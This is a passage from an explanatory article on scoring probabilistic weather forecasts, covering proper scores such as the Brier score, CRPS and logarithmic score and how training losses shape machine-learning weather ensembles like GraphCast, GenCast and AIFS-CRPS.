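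A flat histogram alone does not give that protection. In an example from Gneiting and colleagues, temperature follows a bell curve centred on 0 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm nights and 4 on unsettled ones, and the two kinds of night are equally common. A forecaster issues an equal mixture of bell curves, also centred on 0 °C, with standard deviations of 4 and 2 on unsettled nights and 2 and 1 on calm nights. These forecasts are too narrow on unsettled nights and too wide on calm ones, but the histogram for all nights combined is exactly flat. Their average variance is 6.25, compared with 8.5 for the true distributions, so choosing the sharper of the two forecasts with flat histograms would mean rejecting the true distributions.

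### Scores that reward honesty

Real forecasts are seldom perfectly reliable, so comparing them usually means weighing a loss of reliability against a gain in sharpness. Forecasters do this with a score, which is a penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many nights.

Some reasonable-looking scores encourage exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability of frost and the outcome, counted as 1 for frost and 0 for no frost. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% and says so expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. Forecasting 0% instead lowers the expected penalty to 0.20.

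Squaring the distance removes the incentive. If the forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is smallest when p = q. This is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. A score is proper if stating the true distribution always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other distribution does as well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that the squared error of a distribution's mean is proper but not strictly proper. It never penalises the true distribution, but every other distribution with the same mean does equally well.

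Waghmare and Ziegel also describe how any expected proper score splits into three parts:

expected score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score of climatology, miscalibration is the amount that unreliable probabilities add to it, and discrimination is the amount that telling one night from another takes off. Suppose the chance of frost is 50% on a quarter of nights and 10% on the rest, so frost comes on 20% of nights overall. Climatology always forecasts 20% and has a Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who gives the correct 50% and 10% scores 0.13, because discrimination takes off 0.03. An overconfident forecaster who says 70% and 0% on the same nights has the same discrimination, but miscalibration adds 0.0175, so the score is 0.1475. That is still better than climatology, even though climatology is perfectly reliable.

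### The continuous ranked probability score

For quantities such as temperature, meteorologists mostly use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It is the expected distance of a member from the truth, minus half the expected distance between two members:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the truth, X and X′ are independent draws from the predictive distribution, and E is the average over those draws. The orchard's members were −1, 1, 2, 3 and 5 °C and the thermometer read 3 °C. The members are 1.8 degrees from the truth on average. Two members drawn at random, possibly the same one twice, are 2.24 degrees apart on average. The CRPS is 1.8 minus half of 2.24, or 0.68 degrees. A single value has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error, which is 1 degree for the point forecast of 2 °C.

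The CRPS can also be calculated by taking the Brier score for "colder than this temperature" at every possible temperature and adding up the results. A forecast's expected CRPS is therefore the true distribution's expected CRPS plus a penalty. The penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and true cumulative probabilities, added up over all temperatures. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the CRPS is strictly proper. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) uses this formula to show a limitation. Because the gap is squared, a forecast that understates the chance of cold gets the same expected score as one that overstates it by the same amount at every temperature. A grower who loses ten times as much from an unexpected frost as from a wasted night of heating would not rate the two forecasts equally.

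In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, the forecaster who knew the correct curve had the best average CRPS, 0.56. The chief forecaster with the three students scored 0.61, the unfocused forecaster 0.63, and climatology 0.78. The students beat climatology because they knew roughly where the temperature would be that night.

The CRPS can also separate two fully reliable forecasts with the same mean. Suppose only one of two forecasters can tell calm nights (standard deviation 1 degree) from unsettled ones (3 degrees), while the other always issues an equal mixture of the two bell curves. Both have the same RMSE, but the better-informed forecaster has an expected CRPS of 1.13 and the other 1.19. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves more generally that if two forecasters use their information perfectly, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed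 one never has a worse expected score.

### The fair version for small ensembles

The ordinary CRPS treats an ensemble as a whole distribution, although it is only a sample from one. The score averages the distance between members over all pairs, including each member paired with itself, which makes the average too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n for an ensemble of n members. A reliable ensemble therefore has an expected CRPS 1 + 1/n times that of the distribution it came from, which is 2% too high with 50 members and 10% too high with 10. Leith's formula for squared error gives a similar increase.

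A small ensemble can lower its ordinary CRPS by being too narrow. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calculated which standard deviation gives the lowest expected CRPS when the truth and the members follow bell curves with the same mean. It is 0.38 of the true standard deviation with two members, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight. The same calculation gives 0.96 with 50.

The fair CRPS averages the distance over pairs of different members only. For the orchard, that average is 2.8 degrees instead of 2.24, so the fair CRPS is 1.8 − 1.4, or 0.4 degrees. On average, it is best when the members come from the same distribution as the truth, whatever the ensemble's size. It needs at least two members, since one member contains no information about spread. Ferro's proof also assumes that the members are independent draws, and he shows that no single fair score works for every kind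 of dependence between them.

The correction may change little. For seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France, Ferro found that it lowered the scores by about 5% and did not change their ranking. The correction matters more when the ensembles differ in size. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) notes that similar adjustments can estimate what an ensemble would score with a different number of members.

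*Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation for the scoring library scoringrules, recommends the ordinary version when people will make decisions directly from the ensemble members. A grower who counts frosty members in a five-member ensemble, for example, is affected by its small size. Fair scores suit someone choosing which model to develop, who may later run it with more members.

### The logarithmic score

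The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the observed value. If the forecast for the orchard is a bell curve with mean 2 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and the observed temperature is 3 °C, the density there is 0.176 per degree and the score, using natural logarithms, is 1.74. The logarithmic score depends only on the density at the outcome, while the CRPS depends on the whole distribution. It is also strictly proper.

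The logarithmic score penalizes large misses much more heavily than the CRPS. With the same bell curve, a reading of −6 °C gives a CRPS of 6.9 and a logarithmic score of 9.6, while a reading of −14 °C gives 14.9 and 33.6. The CRPS grows in proportion to the miss and the logarithmic score with its square, so one freak night can dominate the average logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome zero probability density. An ensemble has no density until someone smooths it, so its logarithmic score depends on the smoothing as well as the ensemble.

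At Palmer and colleagues' imaginary casino, the average difference between the casino's logarithmic score and the gambler's is the growth rate of the gambler's money. The gain of 21% a day at Heathrow corresponds to a difference of about 0.19.

### Scoring the cold front

The table gives the expected scores of five forecasts for the cold-front example, with its two equally likely groups around −5 and +5 °C.

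| Forecast | RMSE of its mean | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 5.1 | 2.78 | 2.11 |
| Bell curve with the same mean and variance | 5.1 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Two groups, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 | 5.1 | 2.83 | 5.96 |
| Single value, 0 °C | 5.1 | 5.00 | Infinite |
| Single value, +5 °C | 7.1 | 5.40 | Infinite |

Four of the forecasts have a mean of 0 °C, so they share the smallest possible RMSE. One of them, the single value 0 °C, still has a CRPS 80% larger than that of the true distribution. Its CRPS is only slightly smaller than that of the forecast of +5 °C, whose RMSE is 40% larger.

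The bell curve does much better than either single value because it gives some probability to temperatures far from zero. Its CRPS is about 10% worse than that of the true distribution. The gap is larger under the logarithmic score. A gambler who knew about the two groups and bet against a casino that set its odds from the bell curve would typically multiply their money by about 2.5 each night.

The two scores rate the forecast whose groups are too narrow differently. The CRPS rates it nearly as good as the true distribution, because the forecast puts the probability in almost the right places. The logarithmic score rates it far worse than the bell curve, because the temperature often falls several of a group's standard deviations from that group's centre. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, since propriety guarantees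 only that the true distribution ranks first.

### How well do the scores detect two peaks?

Bertossa and colleagues tested both scores on an artificial quantity whose distribution has two unequal peaks. The quantity has a 75% chance of being drawn from a bell curve centred on −3 and a 25% chance of being drawn from one centred on +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. They argued that a score should be good when the true value falls near a peak and bad when it falls between the peaks.

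The CRPS can give a rare outcome a better score than a common one. Even when the forecast is the true distribution, the CRPS is 0.62 if the outcome is at the larger peak, 1.52 if it is at zero and 3.22 if it is at the smaller peak, although the outcome is within 1 unit of the smaller peak 17% of the time and within 1 unit of zero only about 2% of the time. This happens because, for any forecast, the CRPS is lowest when the outcome is at the forecast's median, so a rare value close to the median gets a better score than a common one far away. The logarithmic score is lower where the forecast density is higher, and is 1.21 at the larger peak, 2.31 at the smaller one and 5.42 at zero.

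This is consistent with a proper score, which guarantees only that the true distribution scores at least as well as any other forecast when both are averaged over the same outcomes. It doesn't guarantee how one forecast's scores on different outcomes will compare. On a night when the truth lands exactly on the smaller peak, a bell curve with the same mean and variance scores 3.05, slightly better than the true distribution. On a night when it lands on the larger peak, which is three times as common, the bell curve scores 0.97, much worse than the true distribution's 0.62. Over all nights, the true distribution averages 1.48 and the bell curve 1.59.

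But the gap between those averages is small. Bertossa and colleagues drew 50-member ensembles from the true distribution and turned each into either a bell curve or a smoothed curve that could have two peaks. Establishing that the smoothed curve was better took more than 16,000 forecast sets with the CRPS and about 70 with the logarithmic score. So the CRPS has little power to detect differences in the shape of a distribution.

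The smoothing causes much of the difficulty. By blurring the two peaks, it lost nearly two-thirds of the possible improvement in the CRPS but only about a third in the logarithmic score. If a forecaster could compare the scores of the true distribution and the bell curve on the same independent nights, about 40 nights would usually be enough with the CRPS and about 20 with the logarithmic score.

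The advantage of the logarithmic score disappeared in ensembles of fewer than about 15 members, but the figures for small ensembles need caution. With ten members, the smoothed curve had a better average CRPS than the true distribution. This is impossible for a proper score when the members contain no information about the particular outcome, so something in that part of the calculation must be wrong.

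Forecasters often correct an ensemble by choosing the adjustment that gives the best past scores, which makes another experiment by Bertossa and colleagues more worrying for practice. They shifted both peaks of the forecast 1.5 units to the left, made the forecast too narrow, and then looked for the correction that scored best. Minimising the logarithmic score of the smoothed curve nearly recovered the true distribution, but minimising its CRPS moved the peaks too far to the right and made the forecast too wide. When the correction used a bell curve, minimising either score put its centre near the gap between the peaks, because a bell curve has only one peak.

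### Choosing a score

Some researchers want the logarithmic score in every evaluation. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues that it has a clear meaning in terms of probabilities and information, which the CRPS lacks. Changing the measurement scale also cannot alter how the logarithmic score ranks forecasts, whereas the CRPS might rank one rainfall forecast higher in millimetres and another higher on a logarithmic scale. *Towards improving the framework for probabilistic forecast evaluation*, which compares scores on forecasts of global temperature over a decade, also favours the logarithmic score but grants that the others may add information.

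Gneiting and colleagues prefer the CRPS because it is less sensitive to a few outliers. It can also be computed directly from ensemble members and has the same units as the forecast variable. These are strong practical advantages, particularly for raw ensembles, which are often too narrow. For a forecast that may have two peaks, it makes sense to report both scores, since the CRPS alone might not reveal a fault that matters to a grower whose threshold lies between the peaks.

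Neither score measures forecasts of very rare events well. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that for any distribution there is another with a nearly identical expected score and a fundamentally different tail. Forecasters who care mainly about floods or gales can use versions of these scores that give extreme values more weight and remain proper.

Bias can also distort the choice between ensembles. ECMWF uses the CRPS of its raw forecasts as the main guide in developing its medium-range system, and warns that this favours too much spread when the model is biased. Suppose a forecast is 1 degree too warm and the true standard deviation is 2 degrees. The CRPS is best with a standard deviation of about 2.25 degrees, because the extra spread partly compensates for the bias. Users who then subtract the bias get an ensemble with too much spread. ECMWF recommends also looking at the CRPS after removing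 the bias.

Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, show how much such corrections can change a comparison. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with its machine-learning ensemble, which is trained on a form of the CRPS, using wind speed forecasts for more than 9,000 stations from July to November 2025. The raw physics-based forecasts were substantially better at every lead time. After both ensembles were statistically corrected, the gap shrank considerably, and the physics-based ensemble's remaining advantage was mostly significant only in the first days of the forecast. Much of the original gap was therefore due to errors that a user with past observations could remove.

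## What happens when weather models are trained for the smallest error?

Developers of machine-learning weather models use scores to train the models as well as to judge their forecasts. A neural network is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, and training gradually changes them to lower a score called the loss. For GraphCast, released in 2023, Google DeepMind used squared error as the loss and trained the model on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. GraphCast takes the two latest weather maps, predicts the map six hours later, and then uses that prediction to forecast another six hours ahead.

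Suppose the network cannot distinguish between 100 evenings in ERA5, and a cold front arrived before dawn on 50 of them. GraphCast has no source of randomness, so it must predict the same temperature for all 100. In the cold-front example, the squared error is smallest at 0 °C, so training pushes the network toward that forecast. If this argument is right, a network trained on squared error should smooth out whatever it cannot predict, and do so more as the lead time grows.

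Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) checked this for waves of different lengths in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. Any weather map is a sum of long and short waves, and the short ones are harder to predict. At each wavelength, multiplying a forecast's departures from normal by their correlation with the truth gives the smallest error. If the correlation is 0.95 for long waves and 0.5 for short ones, the forecast with the smallest error keeps 95% of the height of the long waves and half the height of the short ones.

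The researchers followed temperature waves about 400 kilometres long while they trained a coarser version of GraphCast. After the first adjustments, the ratio of the predicted waves' height to the real waves' height stayed close to the correlation between the two. The network first smoothed the waves, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. This is strong evidence for the argument, because the size of the change in wave height matched the theory, as well as its direction. The smoothing is also visible on real maps, such as GraphCast's forecast of winter storm Eunice in February 2022, which was too weak and too smooth three and a half days ahead.

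### GraphCast's lead over other models

Flattening a forecast lowers its RMSE without adding information, so a low RMSE could come from better prediction or only from smoother maps. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, separated the two by scoring ensembles instead of single forecasts. They compared GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's physics-based single forecast.

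None of the three models was an ensemble, so the researchers made ensembles from forecasts that started at different times. For a five-day forecast of noon on the 10th, they used the nine runs that started every 12 hours from noon on the 3rd to noon on the 7th. Four of these started later than the five-day forecast itself, so nobody could issue such an ensemble in real time, but the method treats every model the same way and needs only an archive of past forecasts. Their archive covered January to October 2018, which was outside the training data of both machine-learning models.

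Both machine-learning models had a lower RMSE than HRES for single forecasts, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. But the three models were nearly tied on the RMSE of the ensemble mean and on the CRPS. Pangu-Weather had the best CRPS at many lead times for the height of the pressure surface about five kilometres up.

Leith's result explains most of this. At a lead time where nothing is predictable, a single realistic forecast has an RMSE 41% larger than a completely flattened one, but the average of nine independent realistic forecasts has an RMSE only 5% larger. Averaging gives the realistic model the smoothing that GraphCast already has, which removes most of GraphCast's advantage.

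GraphCast's ensemble also had less spread for a given error than the others. Brenowitz and colleagues suspected that the cause was its training, in which DeepMind ran the network forward for up to three days and scored every step. Weather six hours ahead is highly predictable, so a network trained only on single six-hour steps loses little detail. A network also scored on forecasts three days ahead can reduce its error by removing detail it cannot predict at that range.

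They tested the idea on another network, SFNO, training it first on single six-hour steps and then on 2, 3, 5, 9 and 11 steps in a row. Each extension lowered the RMSE of single forecasts and also lowered the spread relative to the error. The CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean improved much less. Making the network's internal grid finer increased the spread relative to the error but did not make the forecasts significantly more accurate.

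Brenowitz and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the benchmark. Ensemble members that started at different times are not exchangeable, because the later ones are more accurate, so even a perfect model need not have equal spread and error. The researchers therefore judged the models against an ECMWF ensemble built in the same way. Two neural networks that need very little computing power to run still matched the best physics-based model on scores their developers had not trained them to optimize.

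### Keeping a single forecast sharp

Subich and colleagues changed the loss. For waves of one length, let a be their strength in the forecast, b their strength in reality and c the correlation between the two. The squared error is

a² + b² − 2abc = (a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The first term penalises waves of the wrong strength, and the second penalises waves in the wrong place. The second term also shrinks when a does, so a network can reduce the penalty for misplaced waves by weakening them. Subich and colleagues removed this incentive by replacing ab in that term with the larger of a² and b².

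If b is 1 and c is 0.5, halving the waves lowers the ordinary squared error from 1 to 0.75, but it raises the new loss from its minimum of 1 to 1.25.

Retraining GraphCast with this loss took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor. It reduced the size of the smallest features that GraphCast reproduces at a realistic strength from about 1,250 kilometres to 160 kilometres. Forecasts of hurricane strength and extreme winds improved, and so did the spread of ensembles made with the model.

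In the example above, realistic waves raise the RMSE by about 15%, so the new model gives up some of the accuracy GraphCast is known for. It also still produces one forecast at a time. If a storm could go to either of two towns, a sharp forecast shows a realistic storm over one of them without indicating that it could go to the other.

### Training a network to produce an ensemble

Other developers added randomness to their models so that one starting state can lead to many forecasts. GenCast, Google DeepMind's successor to GraphCast, does this by diffusion. It begins with a map of random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, guided by the recent weather, so different noise leads to a different forecast.

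Diffusion models are also usually trained with squared error. At each step, the network estimates the average of all the clean maps that could lie behind the noisy one. When the map is nearly pure noise, that average is blurry. Each step moves the map only part of the way towards the average, and the remaining noise makes some futures more likely than others. By the last steps only one future fits, so the average is a sharp map. According to *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026), the diffusion model GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable and lead time. The drawback is that every forecast takes many passes through the network.

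A second group of models needs only one pass per time step because it trains directly on the CRPS. It includes AIFS-CRPS from ECMWF, FGN by Alet and colleagues, and FourCastNet 3 from NVIDIA. Training works as follows:

1. The network receives the same starting map two or more times, each time with different random noise, and produces a forecast from each.
2. At every place, the loss takes the average distance of these members from the truth and subtracts half the average distance between the members.
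3. Training changes the network to make the result smaller, and repeats this for many thousands of starting maps.

With two members, the fair version of the CRPS is zero if the truth lies between the members, and otherwise it is the distance from the truth to the nearer member. If the members are 1 and 4 °C, the forecast scores 0 when the truth is 3 °C and 2 when the truth is 6 °C.

The network cannot guarantee a low loss by placing one member very low and the other very high, because it generates each member from separate noise, with no information about the other. If it scatters its forecasts widely, both members will often land far from the truth on the same side. The table shows the expected loss when the truth follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees and the network's forecasts have the same centre.

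| Spread of the network's forecasts | Expected squared error of one forecast | Expected fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.31 |

A network minimizes squared error by ignoring the noise it is given. Training it with the CRPS instead teaches it to use the noise to give its forecasts the right spread. That spread is smaller on nights the network can predict well, so it also learns to respond less to the noise on those nights.

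Two members are enough for this, but if one of them matches the truth exactly, the fair score is zero wherever the other one lies. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a page in its user guide, describes training with four members and an "almost fair" CRPS, probably to avoid this problem. ECMWF says that the members of its operational 50-member ensemble do not have the smoothing of the version trained to give a single forecast, and that the ensemble has slightly too much spread.

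### How reliable the new ensembles are

Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet 3 with 16 ensemble members and tested it with 50 on forecasts from 2020. The spread-skill ratio was close to 1. The rank histograms were slightly domed for the first day, then slightly U-shaped, and gradually flattened. The model scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and almost as well as GenCast.

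Cheon showed that the method can work with little computing. Sonny-ENS gets its randomness from dropout, which switches off a random tenth of certain values inside the network at every step. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but Cheon left it on while forecasting, so each run gives a different result. He trained the network first on RMSE, then briefly on the fair CRPS with two members, and finally on the CRPS of forecasts one to three days long. Three copies of the network contribute 17 members each. Training took 2.7 days in total on one GPU, compared with a reported 160 days on a specialised processor for GenCast.

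In tests on 2022, Sonny-ENS had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time, and its spread-skill ratio averaged 0.99. Training on several steps in a row had damaged the spread of SFNO, but it helped Sonny-ENS, whose CRPS was 2.8% worse without it. The fault that Brenowitz and colleagues found therefore comes from combining multi-step training with squared error, not from multi-step training itself.

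Some of Sonny-ENS's margin over the ECMWF ensemble comes from the starting states. Sonny-ENS started from ERA5, which uses observations made several hours after the starting time, while the ECMWF ensemble started from data available on the day. When Cheon gave Sonny-ENS an operational starting state, its CRPS was 9% to 14% worse one day ahead, but less than 1.5% worse after day ten.

Cheon also found that, for five variables in 2020, the average of the Sonny-ENS members had a smaller RMSE than GraphCast's single forecast from the fourth day on, even though GraphCast was trained for the smallest squared error and Sonny-ENS was not. Differences in design may account for part of this. Another likely reason is that GraphCast feeds a partly averaged map back into itself, and a forecast from an average state is not the average of the forecasts from the individual states, as in the case of Hurricane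 Joaquin.

In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) worked with Aardvark Weather. This model forecasts directly from the measurements of satellites, weather stations, ships and balloons, without a prepared starting state, but it gave only one forecast. They added noise to the part that reads the observations and dropout to the part that steps forward in time, and retrained both on the fair CRPS. Seven versions of the first part, each with seven runs of the second, give an ensemble of 49 members.

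Measured against ERA5 and averaged over days 1 to 10, the spread-skill ratio was 0.96 or 0.97 for five of the six main variables and 0.92 for temperature near the ground. The rank histograms were close to flat. The truth should fall outside the range of a reliable ensemble of this size 4% of the time, and it fell outside this one's range 3.1% to 5.5% of the time one day ahead. The ensemble was less reliable at weather stations, where temperature fell outside its range 6% to 8% of the time.

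These figures are nearly as good as those of Sonny-ENS, yet the forecasts are much worse. The CRPS was 71% higher than that of ECMWF's ensemble for one-day forecasts and 9% to 17% higher for ten-day forecasts. The spread roughly matches the errors, but the errors are large, partly because the model uses a coarse grid and only a small fraction of the available observations.

Even so, the ensemble was far more useful than the single forecast it came from. Almeida and colleagues calculated how much money each would save someone who can pay for protection against unusually high or low values. On a scale where climatology scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, ten days ahead the single forecast scored at most 0.07 and the ensemble 0.32.

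### Predicting the start of the monsoon

Farmers in much of India plant when the monsoon rains arrive, and planting too early can kill the crop. In *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested how well six machine-learning models and ECMWF's physics-based model predict the local date of the first lasting rains. They used the historical pattern of these dates in each area as the baseline.

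For forecasts up to 15 days ahead, one of the models, FuXi-S2S, beat the baseline on all three measures used to score a single date, with a smaller average error, fewer missed onsets and fewer false alarms. But its probabilities had a worse Brier score than the baseline's.

Both results can be true of the same forecasts. Suppose the rains are equally likely to begin in any of six five-day periods, and each year a model correctly predicts only whether they will begin in the first three or the last three. If all its members predict the middle period of the correct half, the predicted date is wrong by 3.3 days on average, against 7.5 days for the historical average date. But the Brier score, added up over the six periods, is 1.33, which is worse than the 0.83 from giving every period a one-in-six chance. If the members were spread evenly over the correct three periods, the score would be 0.67.

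Masiwal and colleagues suggest that the members of FuXi-S2S may be too alike, which would fit this example. They also warn that the result may be due to chance, because only three years of forecasts were outside the model's training data and each year has one onset. The model did better over 2004 to 2021, but that period overlaps with its training data.

Other models besides FuXi-S2S were also overconfident. For most forecasts, the models' probabilities were higher than the observed frequencies. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers monsoon forecasts from a blend of two machine-learning models with corrected probabilities.

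### Adding a machine-learning ensemble to a blend

Weather services often combine several ensembles. In *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*, Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026) added AIFS-CRPS to the British Met Office's high-resolution ensemble, using the software that corrects the Met Office's daily forecasts. They gave the better ensemble 80% of the weight and the other 20%. For winter temperatures at British stations, the blend had a better CRPS than either ensemble alone at every lead time from one to five days, although the Met Office ensemble was better than AIFS-CRPS until day five.

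As with the ensemble mean, the gain comes from disagreement. For a blend with weights w and 1 − w,

CRPS of the blend = weighted average of the two CRPS values − w(1 − w) × D

where D measures how far apart the two predictive distributions are. Suppose the ensembles score 1.00 and 1.10 degrees. With weights of 80% and 20% the average is 1.02, so the blend beats the better ensemble if D is more than 0.02/0.16, or 0.125 degrees.

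At two days, disagreement between the models lowered the CRPS by about 12% below the weighted average. The reduction was about 11% for a blend of the Met Office ensemble and ECMWF's physics-based one, which was almost as accurate overall. It was only about 9% for a blend of ECMWF's two ensembles, probably because AIFS-CRPS was trained on ERA5, which ECMWF made with its physics-based model. The benefit came mainly from combining models that make different mistakes, and a second physics-based model could provide most of it.

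The size of the gain is less certain. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues used scores from the test months to choose which ensemble would get 80%. They also did not correct the scores for ensemble size. The Met Office ensemble has 18 members and AIFS-CRPS has 50, so part of the improvement may come from having more members.

### Where the new ensembles are still weak

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* more directly tests GenCast, ECMWF's AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning. It uses the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of each ensemble, which should contain the truth 90% of the time. From 2022 to 2024, most of the ranges for temperature and rain five days ahead were too narrow, although these models have good CRPS scores and spread-skill ratios. Coverage was worst on days when the truth was extreme.

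Both findings partly reflect the researchers' methods. They interpolated between members to get the percentiles. With the usual interpolation method, the percentile range of even a perfect ensemble would contain the truth only about 83% of the time with 25 members, the size they used for AIFS-ENS, and 87% with 51. They also chose the extreme days by looking at the outcome. If half the variance of the weather is predictable, even a perfect ensemble of unlimited size contains the truth on only about 60% of the days that turn out to be among the warmest 5%. The paper's maps also show large regional faults, for example in GenCast's temperatures over the Andes and India, which are harder to explain by these methods.

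That paper corrects each forecast range with a margin that widens after a miss and narrows a little after a success. The ranges then come to contain the observed value 90% of the time, usually within weeks. Each place, variable and lead time has its own margin. Each corrected range is reliable on its own, but the ranges no longer show which temperatures occur together.

Training on the CRPS has a similar gap, because the loss scores each place separately. In the cold-front example, suppose two neighbouring towns always have the same weather. In a correct ensemble, half the members are cold in both towns and half warm in both. If someone shuffles the members in one town, a quarter become cold in the first town and warm in the second, and another quarter the reverse. Each town's CRPS, spread and rank histogram stay the same, but the forecast chance that both towns freeze drops from 50% to 25%.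 Bonev and colleagues point out that a perfect forecast scrambled this way at every point keeps the best possible CRPS, although its maps are physically impossible.

Real networks do not scramble their maps this badly, because they turn each sample of noise into a whole map and have to start the next step from that map. To guard against milder versions of the fault, Bonev and colleagues added a second CRPS term, which scores the strength and position of waves of every length across the globe. At 15 days, the waves in a single ensemble member were within about 20% of their real strength at every length.

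Other models now produce too much fine detail, the opposite of GraphCast's fault. Bonev and colleagues found this in GenCast and AIFS-CRPS, and Cheon found it in Sonny-ENS, whose members had 31% too much variance at the smallest scales of the near-surface wind at day ten. ECMWF warns that the fields in AIFS-ENS probably fit together less well than those in its physics-based ensemble, that some windstorms are too weak, and that tiny amounts of rain appear far too often.
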